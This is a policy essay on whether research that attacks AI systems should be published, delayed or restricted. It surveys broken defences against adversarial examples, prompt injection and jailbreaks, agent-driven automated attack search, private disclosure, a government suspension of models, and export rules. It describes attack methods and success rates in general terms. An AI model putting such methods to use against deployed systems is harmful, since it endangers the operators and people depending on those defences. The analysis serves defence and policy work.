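There is some evidence that fully disclosing software flaws helps attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that, compared with limited disclosure, full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets, and raised the risk of a first attack. This supports warning defenders before the public rather than keeping flaws secret. The finding may not apply directly to AI, where attacks can be harder to reproduce but fixes also take longer.

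The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have been exploring how well the disclosure practices used for software suit AI safeguards. AISI also works privately with Anthropic and OpenAI to improve their models' security.

The calculation also treats every system as equally important and every fix as immediate. If defenders quickly fix 900 office assistants but need two years to update 100 drones, an f of 90% is misleading, because an enemy could use the paper against the drones during those two years.

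The calculation assumes that any rival who reads the paper can carry out the attack. This overstates the harm of publication, since even RAND's researchers could not reproduce some published attacks. But the calculation also includes only one rival, and publication may make little difference to China while still giving the attack to several other countries.

What the owner knows also differs, which the averages don't show. If nobody discloses the flaw, either all 1,000 systems are exposed or none are, and the owner doesn't know which. After publication, the owner knows that the unfixed systems are vulnerable and can have people check their output or stop using them for dangerous work. A private warning has the same advantage.

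Finally, the calculation counts only systems already in use. A paper can also stop people from buying a defence that doesn't work, which has been one of the main benefits of open attack research.

### Defences that only looked secure

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences for image-recognition models, all published at a leading machine-learning conference. Their designers claimed that all nine could resist an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on spoiling the gradient, which attackers use to work out how to change each pixel.

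One way to spoil the gradient is to clean up each picture with a step that gives an attacker no useful direction. The usual attacks then fail and the defence appears to work, but the model itself may be as easy to fool as before. Athalye and colleagues ran the cleaning step normally but calculated the gradient as if the step had left the picture unchanged, which gave them a rough but usable direction. With this and related methods, they broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly.

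The best surviving defence trained the model on adversarial examples. The model was then 47% accurate on small images under attack, while an undefended model was 95% accurate on unaltered ones. The study left out two defences with mathematical guarantees, so it didn't show that every approach fails.

It also gave later researchers a list of signs that a defence may be weaker than it appears. For example, an attack that takes many small steps should do better than one that takes a single step. If it does worse, the defence has probably only disrupted the attack's search without making the model more secure. Anyone testing a defence can use this list, including people who don't intend to attack a model.

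The same problem returned with language models. In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*, by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of their inventors had reported attack success rates near zero. When the researchers designed attacks for each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. These are some of the results for prompt injection:

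| Defence | How it works | Success of tailored attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text so that the model pays more attention to it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside material | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on example attacks | 96% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate program to detect planted instructions | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and looks for the same actions | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew about the defence |

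A fixed set of older attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. An army that relied on those figures would have thought its AI systems were almost completely safe.

The two figures for MELON are a rare measurement of how much secrecy helps a defence. Keeping the defence secret lowered the attacker's success rate by 19 percentage points, which is useful, but the defence still failed about three times in four. These figures cover only one defence on one model, so secrecy could help more in other cases.

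The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 people. Collectively, the contestants succeeded in all of a selected set of scenarios, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of them. Both could try repeatedly and learn from the results, but an enemy who plants an article can do neither. The rates therefore show that the defences were weak, but not that such an enemy would succeed as often.

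Later studies have found the same pattern. *AutoPI* (2026) cites tests in which attackers with full access got past each of eight defences for AI agents more than half the time. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that attacks tailored to earlier jailbreak detectors succeeded 74% of the time on average. In *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), both models almost completely resisted fixed tricks for disguising a harmful request, and most of the successful attacks came from methods that adjusted to the model's replies.

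Some newer defences have done better in tests run by their inventors. The jailbreak study proposes its own detector and reports that it held up. *APEX* (2026) describes a defence for agents. Adaptive attacks never succeeded against it on two test collections, and the agents could still do most of their work. The APEX team also tried an automated attacker, but it barely improved on the original attacks, and the team acknowledged that a broader test would need stronger ones. The 12 defences also looked good until other people tried to break them, so APEX's result should count for more if its defence withstands attacks by outsiders.

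### Have attackers simply stayed ahead?

The same history can support the opposite conclusion. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers had broken more than thirty peer-reviewed defences against adversarial examples by early 2025. If openness mainly helped defenders, they should have had a reliable defence after a decade. Instead, attackers have steadily gained new methods while defenders have mostly learned what does not work, which means that f in the calculation has stayed low.

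There is also more research on attacks than on defences. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers in the references of 16 survey articles, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In another set of surveys, the ratio averaged 2.15 to 1, and at security conferences it was about 2 to 1.

These counts do not measure whether attackers or defenders are ahead. As Zhang explains, a researcher can publish an attack after breaking one model under favourable conditions, but a defence has to work against many attacks without making the model much less useful. Companies also have little reason to publish the defences they use, so the literature probably makes defenders look weaker than they are. Zhang wants universities and conferences to reward defence research more, rather than publish fewer attacks.

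The broken defences were already weak before anyone published an attack on them, so counting each one as a loss for defenders is also misleading. Publishing an attack may have helped attackers who didn't know how to break a defence, but it also warned everyone who was about to depend on it.

Defenses against prompt injection have improved, as falling attack success rates on Gray Swan's test show. Developers use successful attacks to train the next model. OpenAI did this on a large scale, as *GPT-Red* (2026) describes. It trained an attacking model and a defending model against each other, then used the attacker to harden GPT-5.6.

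But a company doesn't have to publish the attacks it uses for this. Much of the progress could have come from private testing, and outsiders cannot tell how much the companies relied on published research. Publication has been better at exposing bad defences than at producing good ones. Attempts to fix flaws in recognition models have been less successful, so the case for publishing a new attack on them depends more on whether a rival would find it anyway.

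### What happens when AI searches for attacks?

AI systems can now do part of the searching, which should raise q, but in early 2025 they were still poor at it. *AutoAdvExBench* tested whether agents could break a defence when given its paper and code. The best agent broke 21% of the defences from real research projects. Giving an agent a published paper that explained how to break the defence made no significant difference, so the agents were not yet good enough to use it. In the final version, later that year, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the defences from real research projects.

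A year later, published work made a large difference. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 a collection of 33 known attack methods and their results, and had it write and test better ones. One of its methods got harmful requests past an OpenAI safety filter 80% of the time, compared with 48% for the best existing method. Another succeeded in all 50 prompt injection tests against a large version of MetaSecAlign, although the agent had developed it on unrelated models. The best earlier method succeeded 82% of the time after automatic tuning.

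The researchers then took away the collection, leaving the agent with one well-known method and internet access. They scored each attack by its remaining error, which is lower when the model is closer to producing the text the attacker wants. The agent's best score was 2.12 without the collection and 0.12 with it. GPT-5.5 scored 6.03 without it and 1.06 with it. Without the collection, neither agent beat the best existing method after tuning.

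Most of the improvement came from combining and adjusting known methods, and new ideas were rare. This suggests that automation raises q a lot for the next small improvement on a published attack, but less for an attack that requires a new idea. Automation also makes new ideas riskier to publish, because an agent can quickly turn one into many working variants.

China would not need an American model to do this, because an agent running on Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did about as well as the one running on Opus. But *Claudini*'s methods require the target's weights, so they are a more direct threat to a military system built on an open-weight model than to Gemini or a classified recognition model. The researchers released their attacks and code, arguing that secrecy would only help attackers who would have found the weaknesses anyway.

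Other automated attacks need only the model's replies. In February 2026, AISI announced one that produces jailbreaks that work on many different requests, even against the best-defended systems. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, November 2026) describes teams of agents at Google DeepMind that search for prompt injections together. The agents share notes and can see one another's best attempts. In one of the 100 test scenarios, a user asks an assistant to book a tutoring session, and the planted text is meant to make the assistant record somebody's vital signs instead.

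Human testers had almost stopped finding ways to attack recent Gemini models, but the agents still found some. Every model Kurakin and colleagues tested was less resistant to a more capable attacker. The actions the attacks tried to trigger were mostly harmless, so a model might have refused a dangerous one, and the researchers had switched off Gemini's additional defences. Even so, human testers' low success rate evidently does not mean that few attacks remain to be found.

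Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to test models. Kurakin and colleagues say that developers withhold most attackers of this kind for fear of misuse. The only one the team could reproduce rarely succeeded, even against older models. An army or a university that wants to test a model must therefore build its own attacker or trust the company's results.

Hacking into computer networks is a different skill from fooling an AI model. AISI reported in 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step cyberattacks on a simulated network. These tests do not measure whether a model can design a patch that hides a tank or write an instruction that misleads an analyst's AI assistant. However, an AI that is good at hacking could help an enemy steal a model's weights.

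If automated search raises q from 0.7 to 0.9, the break-even share falls from 30% to 10%, which seems to strengthen the case for publishing. But defenders can run the same searches. Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that they would find the attack without the paper, that this does not depend on whether the rival finds it, and that they would fix the same share f of their systems. Silence now leaves an average of

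1,000 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.8f)

systems exposed. Publication still leaves 1,000 × (1 − f), so it is better only if f is above about 36%. That is slightly higher than the original 30%, because the paper now tells the defenders less that they would not have found out themselves.

The chance of 0.8 might be realistic for Google or OpenAI, which can search their own models before release and have the computing power to do so thoroughly. It would be much too high for a small defence contractor that has adapted an open-weight model and never tested it this way. Automation therefore weakens the case for publishing attacks on the big companies' own models, since a private warning would probably be enough, but strengthens the case for publishing attacks on models that many smaller organisations use, if those organisations can defend against them.

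## Which findings could reasonably be restricted, and at what cost?

A researcher who finds a way to attack an AI system can publish it in full or let the government classify it, but they can also warn the people affected, delay the paper, leave out the code, or give the tools only to vetted users. Researchers and companies have tried each of these, and some have worked much better than others.

### Warning people privately

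AI companies seem more likely to fix a flaw when a private warning includes evidence of harm. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) describes a way to extract the reasoning that AI companies hide from customers. Green, a researcher, had disclosed the underlying flaw in May 2026 but, by Green's account, the companies did not acknowledge that it affected security. A second team later sent them full technical details and early results from searching public datasets, where it found 182 credentials such as passwords. All the companies confirmed receiving the report, and the team's attacks then stopped working.

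Britain's AISI routinely gives such warnings. Its red team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The team's leader, Xander Davies, says in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that companies receive the results and "try to fix it, report something back to us".

Academics seem less likely to warn a company before they publish. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology, and none reported doing so. Some of the papers attacked models the researchers had trained themselves, so there was nobody to warn, but others attacked commercial products. Researchers may also not know whom to tell. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that they have no safe and reliable way to report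 jailbreaks. AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre support programmes that invite outsiders to report ways around a model's safeguards, but they warned that sorting the reports could take a lot of work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

Military use makes private warnings harder because a researcher usually doesn't know which public model a military system uses. Google knows that the Pentagon uses Gemini and could pass a warning on, but Meta may not know which contractors have downloaded Llama.

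### Publishing later

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) describes an automated attack that AISI helped develop. The two companies whose models it succeeded against got at least six weeks' notice. Both reproduced the attack with AISI and were working on defences when the paper came out.

Even a short head start can matter. Lent and colleagues cite the security company Rapid7's finding that attackers had used more than half of widely exploited software flaws within a day of disclosure. But an army would probably need more than six weeks to update a fleet of drones.

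Longer delays are harder to justify when others are working on the same thing. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages over several months because it feared misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe record the objection that researchers who find software flaws often wait only about a month before disclosing them. A University of Washington team that built a similar model, Grover, at first gave the larger versions only to researchers who emailed to ask, then released them to everyone several months later. Other groups decided that the security benefits of publishing such models outweighed the risks. OpenAI's staged release therefore delayed access to the technology but could not keep it from becoming widely available.

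### Publishing without the code

A paper can describe a threat without supplying a working attack. *FORGE* (2026) shows how planted documents can mislead AI agents that search many sources and write research reports, which is close to what an intelligence analyst's assistant does. The researchers tested the attack offline and withheld the planted documents and the programs that write them. They published simplified prompt templates, reasoning that defenders need a description of the threat to work on countermeasures.

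Missing code used to be a serious obstacle, but coding agents have made it easier to overcome. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four agents could rebuild selected functions of three AI tools used in biology. The agents had the original training data and either the tool's full paper or only its abstract. They worked without internet access and had 12 hours per attempt.

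One of the tools designs molecules, and its makers have never released the code. All four agents matched its score to within about 2%, even when they had only the abstract, and each attempt cost $12.73 on average. For a well-known protein-design tool, the average was $19.22, and the best agent beat the original's score. No agent clearly rebuilt the most complex tool.

The agents were trying to raise a single score, and they may have remembered code from the two public tools. None of the tools attacks AI models. Still, the results suggest that withholding only the code will often not stop a capable reader for long. They do not show whether withholding the data would work better, because every agent had it.

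Withholding code also hinders defenders. Lent and colleagues found no usable code for 36% of the papers in their survey, so an engineer who wanted to test a model against those attacks would have had to write working code first.

### Limiting tools to vetted users

In June 2026, the US government issued an order against foreign use of Fable and Mythos after a report about a jailbreak. The order restricted the models rather than a paper, and the case concerned misuse rather than subversion. Still, it shows that security officials can act quickly on a finding and that their response can affect many other people.

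Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and given Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Amazon researchers then found a way to get Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon shared its report with the administration on the evening of 11 June, and at least five other companies called officials. The order came the next day and covered even people in allied countries and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

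It is doubtful whether the finding justified this. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion. But Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed the report, told Axios that the researchers had asked only what defenders would normally ask. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would not have been necessary if the company had fixed the problem or paused access.

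Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government let Mythos return first to more than 100 American companies and agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI was asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

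Vetting works better when someone sets it up in advance. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes voluntary arrangements under which Anthropic and OpenAI let British and American government testers examine and strengthen their safeguards. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes a broader scheme for biology, with identity checks on users and levels of access that depend on a tool's risk. A similar scheme could suit a new toolkit for attacking AI models, but it would do little for tools that GARD has already released for free.

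### Keeping the weaknesses of named systems secret

Researchers can sometimes publish a result without identifying the system they studied. Muthupandiyan and colleagues withheld the name of the molecule-design tool because it was commercially sensitive, and withheld the tool's publication date so that readers could not work out the name.

Lent and colleagues describe a wartime example from computer security, in which Singla and co-workers scanned web traffic to study how Russia's invasion had affected Ukraine's critical infrastructure. The researchers protected the sensitive data they collected and, with an NGO's help, reported to the Ukrainian authorities before publishing. The authorities could therefore act on the details, while everyone else learned the general findings.

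SABER is much stricter, and outsiders cannot yet judge how well its secrecy has worked.

### Should safety research be exempt?

American export rules bar people from sharing certain sensitive technologies with foreigners, even inside the United States, but generally exempt academic research. Axios' *Trump administration's proposed export controls could hinder tech research* (2018) noted that this gets more complicated when companies are involved, as they often are. An exemption for all safety and robustness research would protect company laboratories too.

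The best argument for such an exemption is that restrictions can stop people from making a country's own AI safer. For example, according to an article in Lawfare, testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon may break export law even when an American company runs the test in the United States, because many of the best biosecurity experts are foreign. Moussouris made a similar point about Fable, arguing that AI models must be able to help defenders find flaws. Lent and colleagues add that secrecy is hard to maintain and gives people a false sense of security.

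Sometimes it makes sense to give safety technology to a rival. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, explain that both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and that the devices were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets.

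But Bucknall and colleagues also provide the best argument against a blanket exemption, because they find that the risk depends on the kind of safety research. Working with a rival could improve everyone's AI, improve the rival's AI more than others', expose sensitive information, or let the rival plant a backdoor. They consider shared protocols and ways of verifying claims about AI systems less risky than shared infrastructure and evaluations. A study of how AI might attack a country's digital infrastructure, for example, may need detailed knowledge of that infrastructure. Publication can expose the same sensitive information, though it doesn't let readers plant a backdoor.

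The label "safety research" is also too easy to claim. SABER's attacks measure how robust a drone is, and Arditi and colleagues' method for removing refusals is interpretability research. A blanket exemption for safety research would cover both, whatever they revealed. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security argued for withholding harmful computer science research in rare cases. In Axios' *Computer science's public safety question*, Scharre suggested withholding findings that are hard to discover but easy to reproduce. Brent Hecht, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, thought researchers should publish even harmful findings, along with ways to reduce the harm.

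Few of these people want an absolute rule. The Lawfare article proposes targeted changes to export law, and the *FORGE* team withheld its tools while arguing for disclosure. Anthropic objected to the Fable order but accepted, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set out in law. Judging each finding makes more sense than exempting or restricting a whole field.

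### Four tests

These arguments suggest four questions to ask about a finding.

- **Does it name a fielded system?** A paper can identify a system without naming it, for instance by describing an unusual combination of sensors. If it reveals an untreated weakness in a military system, it gives an enemy a specific target and tells most other readers little that they need.
- **Does it work without the weights?** If an attack needs secret weights, protecting the weights may be enough. If the weights are public or the attack needs only queries, many more people can use it.
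- **Can it be fixed?** If so, a private warning and a delay give the owner time to act. If not, publication helps attackers for longer, but the owner still has to know that the system is unsafe.
- **Would others find it soon?** If they would, secrecy gains little time and denies defenders the warning.

Anthropic's four proposed criteria for judging jailbreaks overlap with these questions. They are how much new capability a jailbreak provides, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to obtain. Easy availability makes a jailbreak more urgent for a company to fix, but it weakens the case for restricting publication, because holding back another paper about a widely known technique would achieve very little.

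Here is how the tests apply to five kinds of finding:

| Finding | Names a fielded system? | Works without the weights? | Can it be fixed? | Would others find it soon? | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General attack algorithm | No | Some do | Partly | Probably | Warn affected developers, then publish |
| Tested attack on a fielded drone | Yes | Possibly | Yes, but slowly | Probably not, unless they have the drone or a similar model | Keep secret and tell the operator and manufacturer |
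| Steering method for an open model | No | No, but anyone can download them | Not in copies people already have | Yes | Publish |
| Measured poisoning threshold | No | Yes | Partly, by checking data and scanning models | Probably, given enough computing power | Publish the number but not the poisoned data |
| Attack taxonomy | No | Does not apply | Does not apply | Others already know most of it | Publish |

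The pattern that fooled the drone is the clearest case for secrecy, although the researchers might still be able to publish the general lesson. If the pattern worked because the drone's model relied too heavily on the outline of a vehicle's roof, other developers could check their own models for that weakness without seeing the pattern or learning which drone it fooled.

Whether to restrict the general algorithm is harder to decide. A rival using agents like those in *Claudini* could probably produce something similar. An attack that depends on the newest closed models might stay out of reach for longer. AISI found that two leading open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap is only a rough guide to how long secrecy about attacks on AI might last.

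A steering method for an open model could also help an enemy if a contractor used that model in a military system. But keeping the method secret would not remove the weights from anyone's computer, and the government has no obvious point at which to check such models. According to the Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026), the administration has left open-weight models out of its voluntary safety-testing framework.

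Souly and colleagues handled their poisoning threshold as the table recommends. If they had tested a trigger hidden in a particular company's model, they would have needed to warn that company privately before publishing that detail.

The tests also help with the AI Forge example, in which a university team's planted instructions work on a model available on GenAI.mil. The method works without access to the model's weights, the developer can probably reduce its success rate, and others may well find it soon. The team should warn the developer and the Pentagon, wait several weeks, and then publish the method without the exact instructions that worked. It should also leave out anything it has learned about the Pentagon's own installation.

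### Who pays for restriction

Engineers without security clearances protect most of the AI that civilians use in cars, hospitals and banks. If the government classified a general attack, these engineers could not test their systems against it. Under the Fable order, such engineers lost access for two weeks or more to Mythos, which their companies had used to find flaws in their own software.

Allies can lose access even when nobody suspects them of wrongdoing. Britain's AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, yet the order barred all foreign nationals, on its face including those testers. American organisations regained access to Mythos on 26 June, but Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners at the end of the month. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, raises the concern that "a narrow few" increasingly decide, on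 national security grounds, who may use such models.

If a colleague shows controlled technology to a foreign-born researcher in the United States, the law treats this as an export to the researcher's country of nationality. Companies can limit the damage with a technology control plan, which sets out who may see what. Just Security argues that a good plan gives most employees the access they need and isolates the few cases that require a licence. But a plan takes staff and money, which a small university group may not have. A broad rule would also affect existing work with China, which overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, according to Bucknall and colleagues.

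Some people use these attacks to resist surveillance or to hold the owners of AI systems to account. *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of photographers who alter pictures of a protest so that facial recognition cannot identify the people in them. People can use an inference attack to check whether a company trained its system on their photographs, which might help them sue. If a lender keeps its model secret, extracting the model may be one of the few ways to find out whether it uses race or gender. The threat to these people is the system's operator, so a better defence can leave them worse off. For example, a government that can no longer recognise masked faces might start identifying people by how they walk.

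Restrictions would probably hurt protesters more than police forces, because a police force can buy secret research from a contractor. But open publication doesn't protect protesters completely, since the companies that make surveillance systems can read the same papers and harden their products.

### The cost of one serious disclosure

These restrictions do harm, but a single disclosure could do more than all of them together. Suppose a paper gives the exact pattern that hides vehicles from a type of drone that an army is using in a war. The enemy could defeat much of the drone fleet at once, and soldiers could die while the army retrained the model. Nobody can undo the disclosure once the enemy has read the paper, whereas the government can lift a restriction, as it did with Fable after 18 days.

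This possibility does not necessarily justify restricting everything. Suppose a field produces 200 findings a year, and restricting each one costs 1 unit in lost defences and lost talent. One of the findings would cause 500 units of damage if published. Restricting all of them gives a net benefit of

500 − 200 = 300

Suppose that reviewers instead use the four tests to restrict five findings and have a probability p of including the dangerous one. The average net benefit is

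500p − 5

This is better than restricting everything if p is above 0.61. If there is also a 50% chance that the enemy would find the weakness anyway, secrecy prevents only 250 units of damage on average. Restricting everything then gains a net 50 units, and the tests do better than that if p is above 0.22.

The numbers are invented, and a year with no dangerous finding would make blanket restriction look much worse. But the calculation shows that the case for a narrow rule depends on whether reviewers can recognise the dangerous finding. That should be fairly easy when a paper names a drone, but harder when a general method happens to work on a system the reviewers have never heard of. They would then need someone with access to classified systems to try the method before publication.
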